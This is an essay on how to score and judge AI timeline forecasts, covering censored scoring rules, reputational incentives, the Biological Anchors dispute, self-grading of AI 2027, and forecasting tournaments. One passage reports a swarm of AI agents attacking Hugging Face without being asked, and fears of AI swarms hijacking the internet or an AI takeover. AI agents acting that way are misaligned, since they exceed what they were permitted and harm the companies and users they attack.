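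The statistician Philip Dawid named this the prequential approach in 1984. It gives forecasters no reason to hide a change of mind, since a revision leaves their scores for earlier years unchanged and the old forecast stops counting from the day they replace it. It also avoids counting the same quiet years many times, as would happen if every revision were scored as a separate forecast.

### Scoring before the event has happened

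When a medical trial ends, some patients are often still alive, and researchers know only that these patients survived to the end of it. Statisticians call such data right-censored. Until AGI arrives, we have to judge forecasts of it with the same kind of data, because we know only that it has not arrived yet.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give a general method, which is to cut off the forecast at the same point as the data and score what remains. For the logarithmic score, let F(c) be the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the cutoff c. If it happened at an earlier time t, the score is the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to t. If it hasn't happened, the score is

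ln(1 − F(c)).

After five quiet years, A's score is ln 0.328, or −1.12, and B's is ln 0.859, or −0.15. The scores differ by ln 2.6, and 2.6 to 1 are the odds against A, so this is the same calculation as before.

The Brier score also works if the judge turns each forecast into a series of questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of year one, by the end of year two, and so on up to year five. After five years without AGI, A's average score is 0.24 and B's is 0.01, where lower is better. If AGI had arrived in year one, A's average would have been 0.32 and B's 0.84.

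*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a related score which, when the event hasn't happened, counts only the probability that the forecaster placed before the cutoff. Jonkers and colleagues point to later work showing that this score need not be proper. Suppose the cutoff is the end of year one. If AGI has arrived by then, the score also rewards forecasters for giving a high probability to arrival by year two, year three and so on, but if it hasn't, the score ignores those years. Forecasters therefore do best by claiming that AGI is certain by year two, whatever they believe. Ignoring everything after the cutoff in both cases fixes this.

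No score can test the part of a forecast that lies beyond the cutoff. If two people give the same probabilities for every year through 2030, but one has a median of 2050 and the other 2100, they will have the same score in 2030. The method also assumes that the choice of cutoff gives no information about how close the event was. A date fixed in advance, such as the end of 2030, meets this assumption. It fails if a critic chooses to add up the scores just after a disappointing product launch, or if an enthusiast waits for a good one.

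Judges can also grade the steps that should come before the main event. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report as showing that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Grading the steps gives earlier results, but they depend on which steps the grader picks. It also works only for forecasters who have described the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor published no month-by-month scenario, so judges cannot tell whether progress is ahead of what they expected.

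### Forecasts of catastrophe

People could still be around after AGI arrived to check who had predicted it, but nobody would survive extinction to do the same. Suppose forecaster D puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% a year and forecaster E puts it at 0.1%. An onlooker who initially trusted them equally should have 37% confidence in D after five years of survival. Forecaster A also lost a little credibility each year that AGI didn't arrive, but stood to gain a lot if it did. D loses credibility in a similar way, but if extinction happened, no onlooker would be left to gain confidence in D.

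Even a proper scoring rule fails to reward honest forecasts of extinction. If someone states a probability p for extinction and it doesn't happen, their Brier score is p², where lower is better. Judges can only calculate scores in that case, so the best answer is always zero, even for a person who believes 20%. People who value honesty may state 20% anyway, but their record will look worse than that of someone who never worried about extinction.

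The failure of every past prediction that the world would end is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that current predictions will fail too. Anyone alive to read the list of failures would see the same list, however good the predictions had been. Survival mainly rules out high risks. A century of survival would be almost impossible if the risk of extinction were 50% a year, but it would have a 37% chance if the risk were 1% a year.

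Some people go further and argue that survival is no evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie answered this with a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers still argue about such cases, but Leslie's answer seems right here. Someone who was 90% sure that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and is alive in 2031 should reconsider the assumptions behind that forecast.

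A fairer test needs predictions of disasters that people would survive, so that someone could check whether they happened. Amodei (2026) made one in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But he gave no probability and was describing what a swarm could do, so a 2027 without such an attack would count only weakly against him. The same is true of Christiano, who by Mowshowitz's account spoke in November of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

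### Warnings that change the outcome

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager warned about this in a 1993 *Computerworld* article, "Doomsday 2000". By the late 1990s governments and companies were repairing their programs, at a worldwide cost that the research firm Gartner estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion. Only scattered faults occurred on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never serious.

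The quiet New Year couldn't settle this by itself. Suppose a worried engineer had put the chance of serious failures at 90% without repairs and 5% with them, while a sceptic had said 10% and 1%. After the repairs, a quiet day was 95% likely on the engineer's view and 99% likely on the sceptic's. It therefore multiplied the odds that the engineer was right by 0.96, which barely changed them. A quiet day without repairs would have multiplied them by 0.11. To find out who was right, people had to look at computers that nobody had fixed.

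Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin noted that countries and small firms that had made few repairs also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that many of these places depended less on computers and benefited from fixes that software suppliers made for all their customers. They can also point to tests in which engineers set the clocks forward on unrepaired systems and watched programs fail. Those tests come closer to checking the original warning, which was about what would happen if people did nothing.

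Warnings about AI may face the same difficulty. In September Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. He cited the Hugging Face incident and said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation. He thought slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

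Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has slowed down a little. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

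Nobody outside Anthropic can say what part, if any, the forecasts played in the delay. The AI Futures Project called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in its 10 November forecast, and the delay became public less than three weeks later. But Amodei's first essay came before both that forecast and METR's report, and he had reasons of his own. A judge can score the forecasts without knowing whether they influenced the delay, because the score depends on whether the pace changed and by how much.

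A six-week pause changes a broad forecast only slightly. If the whole industry stopped for six weeks and then carried on as before, A's probability of AGI in that year would fall from 20% to about 18%, so a year without AGI would still count against A nearly as much as usual. During a two-year stop, AGI would be unlikely to arrive on either view, so its absence would not support B's view.

(Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Investors who believe that AGI is three years away may pay for the data centres that make it possible, and a sceptic could then complain that A had helped to make A's forecast come true.)

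### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

One way to deal with this is to forecast what will happen if nobody slows AI down, as the AI Futures Project now does. In August Lifland and colleagues admitted that their earlier documents had implied that their forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the group had assumed there would be none. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. By November they had changed the condition to "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to meet because some company is always going a little slower than it could.

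A minister deciding whether to slow AI down needs a forecast of what will happen without a slowdown, because one that already includes the minister's decision is no help in making it. A student choosing a degree needs an ordinary forecast, which includes the chance of a slowdown.

The objection is that the condition can protect a forecast from ever failing. If no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, the forecasters can attribute that to a slowdown, and they can already cite Anthropic's six-week delay. Amodei called that delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. One extrapolation behind the November forecast gives a date of December 2027, which a six-week delay could push into 2028. Whether the forecast had failed might then depend on whether six weeks counts as "substantial".

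Forecasters can meet most of this objection by also stating how likely they think a slowdown is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 10% chance that there is a slowdown. If a slowdown happens, the 60% forecast is still excused from scoring, but the slowdown forecast gets a logarithmic score of −2.3, worse than the −0.7 of a rival who gave a slowdown a 50% chance. The forecaster should also define a slowdown in advance, for example as six months in which none of the three largest developers starts a new frontier training run, and name someone else to decide whether it occurred.

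Even with a precise condition, discarding the years with a slowdown can make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose that in 100 versions of next year in which nobody intervenes, AGI arrives in 20, as A expects. Now suppose governments notice the danger in half of those 20 and stop development just in time. That leaves 90 versions without a slowdown, and AGI arrives in 10 of them, or 11%. A was right about what would happen if nobody intervened, but A's 20% will look almost twice too high to a judge who discards the years with a slowdown. This is the censoring problem again, because the slowdowns came when AGI was near. It could easily happen in practice, since Amodei's first reason for slowing down is that AI is speeding up.

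Judges will also need a way to tell whether progress has slowed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, notes that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this measure could help pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. If it began to fall more slowly, the cause could be a decision to hold back or an obstacle that no company knew how to get past. Only the obstacle would be evidence for B. To tell the two apart, a judge would have to know what the companies chose to do, such as when they started each training run and how much computing power they left unused.

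## How reputation decides who is called prescient and who careful

Judges who score whole probability distributions can treat short and long timelines fairly, but forecasters are mostly judged by journalists, colleagues and employers, who rarely calculate a score. They tend to remember one date per forecaster and compare it with what happened. The table shows what a forecaster is usually called for each combination of remembered date and outcome.

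| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster said early | Prescient | Alarmist |
| Forecaster said late | Complacent | Careful |

Forecasters choose what to predict, but they don't control the outcome they are judged against. Someone who thought early arrival was 55% likely and someone who thought it was 95% likely may both have told a reporter "by 2030", and both will get the same label, such as "prescient" if AI arrives by then.

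People with short timelines sometimes complain that others judge forecasters more harshly for predicting AI too early than for predicting it too late. They say people will excuse the second mistake as reasonable on the evidence of its day, but will hold the first against the forecaster for years. A proper scoring rule would give both forecasters the same bad score if each had given a 10% chance to what then happened.

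Others see a bias in favour of boldness, because a single bold success earns more credit than it deserves. Both complaints could be true. Suppose a forecaster gains one point of reputation for a correct forecast, loses none for a wrong "late" forecast, and loses three for a wrong "early" one. Someone who cares only about reputation should then say "early" only if they think early arrival is more than 80% likely, so many people who privately lean early will say "late". If a correct "early" forecast earns seven points instead, the threshold drops to 36%, and some people who privately lean late will say "early". Economists have studied both kinds of pressure.

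### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained why managers might ignore good private information and copy each other. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers get useful information and the rest get noise, but no manager knows which kind they are. Employers later see how the investment turned out and judge each manager's ability. The key assumption, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, is that smart managers all see part of the same truth, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

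Suppose manager A makes an investment decision and manager B decides after seeing it. Half of all managers are smart, and the smart ones all get the same signal, which is right 80% of the time. The others get signals that are no better than a coin toss. Employers who assume each manager acts on their own signal should put the chance that B is smart at 46% if both managers are wrong, but at only 13% if B alone is wrong. The chance is also higher if both are right (65%) than if B alone is right (53%), because disagreement suggests that one of them was guessing. If good and bad investments are equally common and B's signal contradicts A's decision, the two managers are equally likely to be right. B's rating will then average about 56% after copying A and 33% after disagreeing, so B does better on average by copying, and the employers lose B's information.

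Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd even if smart managers don't tend to make the same mistakes. Once manager A has invested, manager B has some reason to think the investment is good. If B's own information is only mildly discouraging, B will still expect the investment to succeed and, wanting above all to look right, will invest too.

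An AI researcher whose colleagues all expect AGI around 2050 is in much the same position as B. If she says 2030 and AGI doesn't arrive by then, she alone is wrong, whereas if she says 2050 and it arrives in 2030, her colleagues are wrong too. In these models, the same incentive can also favour early dates. If her colleagues all expected AGI in 2028, she would risk being wrong alone by saying 2050.

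### The rewards for standing out

A forecaster who wants to look well informed and one who wants to win a prize will distort their forecasts in opposite directions, according to Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose the usual view puts AGI in 2045, a forecaster's own research points to 2031, and she considers the two equally reliable. Her honest forecast is the average, 2038. (If they weren't equally reliable, she would weight them accordingly.)

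Her audience will later work out what her research showed and rate her by how close it came to the true date. Her best guess at the true date is 2038, so she would like them to think her research pointed there. To make them think so, she has to announce a date halfway between 2038 and 2045, in 2041 or 2042. An audience that understands this incentive will stop taking her forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters' concern for their reputation then makes their forecasts vaguer, and so less useful, rather than biased.

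In a contest where only the closest forecast wins, she should instead announce a date earlier than 2038. If AGI arrives early, few rivals will have predicted it, so she will share the prize with fewer people. The evidence that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite fits the contest better, because professional forecasters' high predictions tend to be too high and their low ones too low, as they would be if the forecasters were exaggerating.

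Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that a contest can even make people who agree completely appear to disagree. Suppose everyone who makes the winning forecast shares a prize P. If outcome x has probability f(x) and n(x) people predict it, each of them can expect to win

P × f(x) / n(x).

If one forecast offers a larger expected prize than another, people will switch to it until the advantage disappears. The number of people making each forecast is therefore proportional to the probability that it is right. If 100 forecasters all believe that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving before 2030, and they care only about the prize, five will predict that it will arrive by then, even though they all think it unlikely.

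Most employers also pay for accuracy, which keeps forecasts closer to the average. Laster and colleagues therefore expected the forecasters who depend most on publicity to differ most from the consensus, and tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning. Mitchell and Pearce found a similar pattern among the Wall Street Journal's economists in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*.

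The independent forecasters may have been worse at forecasting, since they also made the largest errors. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters change their predictions too much when news arrives, and that people who don't call themselves professionals do the same. The nonprofessionals presumably have less publicity to gain, so some of what looks like strategic boldness is probably overreaction.

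Forecasters in this business seem to have suffered little when their bold predictions failed. Newspapers and newsletters celebrated the best forecaster of the year by name, but had good reason not to name the worst, because the firms supplied their forecasts free and could stop. Laster and colleagues also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", that journalists call people with extreme views whether or not they turn out to be right. *2010 the year in failed predictions* gives the example of the writer James Howard Kunstler, who apparently kept his fans after his dire forecast for that year failed.

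### Lucky hits and safe refusals

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh evidence well seldom predict them, while people who overreact to what they have just heard predict them often and are sometimes right.

Suppose one forecaster in five is reckless and predicts a crash half the time, whatever the evidence. The others are careful and foresee only one crash in ten. When a crash comes, 56% of those who predicted it will be reckless.

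Denrell and Fang tested their argument with laboratory experiments and with three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013). Sung Won Sohn was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation, and he credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

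Three years is a short record. Denrell also goes too far when he says bold successes reveal nothing about competence. If the careful forecasters in the example could foresee six crashes in ten, 83% of the people who predicted a crash would be careful forecasters. How strongly a correct prediction indicates competence therefore depends on how foreseeable the event is, and nobody knows how foreseeable AGI is.

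Judging people by average accuracy also overrates those who never predict anything unusual. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes a security guard who decides every noise is the wind, a doctor who tells every patient it's nothing, and a futurist who says no new technology will change anything. All three are almost always right, but Alexander points out that a rock with the answer painted on it would be right just as often.

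If burglars come one night in a thousand, a guard who never looks and always says "it's the wind" is right on 99.9% of nights. A second guard looks, catches 90% of burglars, and raises a false alarm on 2% of other nights. The second guard is right on only 98% of nights but is the only one worth hiring. The first guard says the same thing with or without a burglar, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should feel safer. Alexander worries that people do feel safer, because they think an expert has checked.

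Someone who has answered "not yet" to every claim about AGI has a perfect record so far, but that record is almost no evidence of whether they would notice AGI coming. The record of someone who has always answered "soon" is worse but equally uninformative.

### The quarrel over Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report forecasting transformative AI around the early 2050s. She used biological comparisons, such as the processing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then estimated how fast the supply of computation would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and better algorithms got more out of each chip.

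In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls Cotra's report "incredibly prescient" in many ways because AI did improve mainly through more computation and measurably better algorithms. But he no longer finds her forecast date plausible. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year; according to later data, the figure was about 200%. She expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

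Astral Codex Ten puts the gap to be closed at twelve orders of magnitude. At constant rates, closing it would take roughly 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the 22 years to 13.

Cotra's main source had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on transformative AI. Later research suggested that progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve. In the rough calculation, her caution accounts for less than four of the ten lost years, and her choice of source accounts for most of the rest. She was honest that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other,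 but as the blogger Nostalgebraist complained, that meant she had spent her time on the wrong things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been much harsher. In a 2021 essay he called biological comparisons a trick that never works, and he has since written that events proved him clearly right. He blames Open Philanthropy more than Cotra, because it sponsored her estimate and, in his view, let the estimate guide its decisions.

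Daniel Kokotajlo defends the report and considers his own forecasts a continuation of it. He remembers changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answers that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the date must come from the forecaster's intuition. Kokotajlo replies that working with the spreadsheet changed his intuition. Other defenders point out that many people in Cotra's circle at the time expected AGI even later, and that within two years she had moved her own date to 2040.

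Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the biological comparisons, which nobody could check and which ranged from one brain's lifetime to the whole of animal evolution, but weaker against the growth rates, which people can measure. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2043. When John Crox later put measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030. The earlier date came from measurements rather than intuition, though Crox made the correction when many people already believed in 2030 for other reasons.

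Yudkowsky's record in this dispute is mixed. He expected shorter timelines partly because he thought researchers would find a new approach to AI before the current one succeeded, and so far they haven't needed one. He also declined to name a year in the essay, so nobody can score his accuracy against Cotra's.

It's also too early to say that Cotra's date has failed. AGI hasn't arrived, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expects it in 2050 if it comes this century. Her growth rate was wrong, though, and the people who discuss her report most have moved to earlier dates. If AGI does arrive around 2030, her forecast will have missed badly, because according to Astral Codex Ten her model gave less than a 10% chance to a date that early. A forecaster who had given it 40% would have assigned more than four times her probability to the actual outcome.

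### The title of *AI 2027*

Critics such as Gary Marcus treat the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that its authors later abandoned. The authors reply that 2027 was close to the year most of them thought most likely, though earlier than their median estimates, and in November 2025 they added a note to the scenario saying so.

The defence is accurate, but it isn't enough. In a broad forecast, the most likely year may have only a 15% chance, so a title that names it will probably turn out wrong even if the forecast is excellent. Few readers will guess this from the title. A precise, early year also attracts attention, as the contest models would predict, whether or not the authors chose it for that reason. A line under the title giving each author's median would have prevented most of the confusion.

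Critics who judge AI 2027 by its title are judging something that none of its authors gave as their full forecast. If AGI arrives in 2027, many people will call the title prescient, even though Lifland thought in April 2025 that AGI was more likely than not to arrive in 2031 or later. If it doesn't, the title will make him look more wrong than his probabilities were.

### Different audiences, different verdicts

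In these cases, people didn't consistently excuse caution and punish boldness. Alexander largely excuses Cotra's cautious forecast, but Yudkowsky doesn't. Kokotajlo made a bold forecast, and Marcus held the later dates against him, while other forecasters kept treating him as a leading authority.

Scharfstein and Stein's model suggests that forecasters lose reputation mainly by differing from their own peers. A forecast of 2050 now sounds odd in the circles where Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo argue, as a forecast of 2027 does on a panel whose median expert says 2050. Each group may therefore excuse the kind of mistake its own members tend to make.

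A forecaster's reputation may also depend on how closely the audience follows the subject. The 1999 paper by Laster and colleagues distinguishes heavy users of forecasts, who monitor accuracy closely, from occasional users, who turn to whoever did best last time. A company planning data centres will notice a forecaster's misses, while most newspaper readers will hear of the forecaster only after a hit. A bold forecaster could therefore easily lose heavy users while gaining occasional ones.

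Forecasters in either row of the table can face suspicion about their motives. Astral Codex Ten lists some of the usual accusations, including that AI forecasters choose distant dates so nobody can check their predictions, and that they choose near ones because they hope to live forever.

This evidence is thin because it consists of a few famous people. Anyone who lost their audience after a bold forecast failed is unlikely to come up in the argument. A proper test would ask readers to rate pairs of failed forecasts, one too early and one too late, that gave the same probability to what happened.

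### Whole records and short ones

Denrell advises judging forecasters on all their predictions, including the dull ones and the misses, rather than on one spectacular success. This works well against reckless forecasters because their false alarms then count. But a guard who never looks and always reports no burglary will still have a good record, because burglaries are rare.َAssessing that record also requires comparing it with a simple baseline, such as how often burglaries happen.

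Even ten years of forecasts may not be enough to identify the best forecasters. Laster and colleagues compared the forecasts of 38 firms with the average forecast over two periods. Four firms beat the average from 1977 to 1986 and ten did from 1987 to 1995, but no firm did so in both periods.

Most AI forecasters have short records. If 38 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them gets all five right, and that person may well be the one podcasts invite. Nobody can build a record of predicting when AGI arrives, because it can happen only once.

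A judge can learn more from a single forecast by grading its parts, as Alexander did with Cotra's report and as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with *AI 2027*. But the parts are hard to weight. Cotra was close on two of the four factors that drove the growth of effective computing power, yet the forecast date may still be off by twenty years.

When forecasters' track records are too short to rank them, the average forecast is usually a safer guide than any one forecaster. Over the whole period, the average beat all but one of the 38 firms in the growth data. Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. Cotra and Davidson, for example, both underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

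## What scored AI forecasts from 2022 to 2026 have shown

Individual forecasters have short records, but since 2021 several research groups have collected AI forecasts from many people and later checked them. If people in one camp understand AI better, they should have beaten the other camp on at least some of these questions. Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, and forecasters in a group that assumed fast progress predicted AI test scores more accurately than those in groups that didn't. But these groups rarely answered the same questions, and nobody has shown that the people who best forecast the next year or two will also be the most accurate about 2050.

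### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do a year later on two tests, MATH (a set of school competition problems) and MMLU. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that forecasters in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023 again underestimated progress, although they knew about the first surprise. Steinhardt found that AI experts had underestimated it even more than the forecasters had.

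The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and the institute later recruited sceptics from among them for its adversarial collaboration. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, let them argue again, and asked for new forecasts.

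By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results. (QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages.)

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
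| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts gave these results a 24.6% probability and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%, so the results surprised both groups, but surprised the superforecasters much more.

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raised all four scores, so the results overlap. As a rough guide, statisticians treat n questions with an average correlation of r as worth

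n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.6, which is only a guess, the four results are worth about 1.4 questions. The typical ratio in the table is 2.8, so the evidence favours the experts by about 4 to 1 (2.8^1.4). That is enough to take an onlooker from even odds to 80% confidence in the experts' view of AI, but far from enough to settle the matter.

The experts may also have done better on AI because experts tend to expect rapid progress in whatever field they work in, and AI moved fast. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology too, and that made their forecasts less accurate. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a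 kilogram, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50.

On the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the third percentile.

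Individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula.

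Experts did worse than forecasters in Steinhardt's contest but better than superforecasters in the institute's. Each contest had only a handful of overlapping AI questions, so neither shows that experts are generally better or worse at forecasting AI.

### A crowd with short timelines

Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected much more of AI. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, found the 421 respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes them as fairly junior. Of them, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less.

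Around the end of 2024, a group of forecasters predicted where AI would stand a year later. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
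|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests for professionals | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
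| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On most of the tests the median forecast was close, and the errors went in both directions. The overall median for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but this is less impressive than it looks because early and late respondents made opposite errors that partly cancelled out. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median among those who answered later was around 10% too high.

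The respondents' least accurate forecasts were about revenue. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many of those who explained their reasoning also expected too little growth. They predicted that revenue would double or triple, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

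Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. For each of the five tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, compared with 58% for revenue. Respondents seem to have judged their uncertainty about test scores quite well, but seven questions are too few to show much, because one surprising result can fall outside most people's ranges.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Those medians earn an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.)

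The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate that people with long timelines predict. The test scores fit the first half of his suggestion. Revenue, the nearest thing to a measure of usefulness in the survey, grew faster than even the respondents expected. But public concern about technology barely moved, so the respondents were wrong about how quickly wider society would react.

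### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

A scenario like *AI 2027* is harder to get right than a survey answer because it has to be right about many things at once. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by calculating the pace of real progress relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction. If a quantity reached some level after six months in the scenario but after nine months in reality, its pace was 6/9, or 67%. The overall pace for 2025 was 65%, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario.

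The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. It put the leading AI company's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. Valuations reached $500 billion in October, not in June as in the scenario.

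Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave a lower pace of 58% to 66%. Their reasoning seems sensible. They didn't want the computing forecasts to dominate, because they thought the real uncertainty was about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

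They also had to decide exactly what they had predicted, because a graph they had shared of AI's expected time horizon on coding tasks contained an error. METR's results for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time were moving at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected run of the forecasters' model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Critics could reasonably insist on the lower figure because readers had seen the mistaken line, while someone checking whether the underlying model works would use the higher one.

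Their lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. An essay on the blog Second Thoughts cited it as a sign that the most important part of the scenario was far behind schedule. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the grade was low mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in April 2025. They hadn't yet seen a METR trial in which programmers took longer to do their work when they could use AI tools.

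Suppose, for example, that forecasters predict the speed-up will grow from 10% to 16% within a year. They later decide that it was only 5% at the start and has since grown to 11%. It has grown by the six points they predicted, but measured from their original 10%, it has grown by only one of those six points, a pace of 17%. A single number can't show that they were right about the growth but wrong about the level. Lifland also called the present value "more of an educated guess", because nobody can observe it directly.

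The later figure of about 75% dates from August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise and found a range of 70% to 90%. The increase doesn't clearly show that AI had sped up, because they had removed some old predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, and had split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Their least accurate prediction was about public concern over AI, which the survey respondents had also clearly got wrong. They also marked down a chapter set in mid-2026 in which China combines its AI projects and prioritizes computing power.

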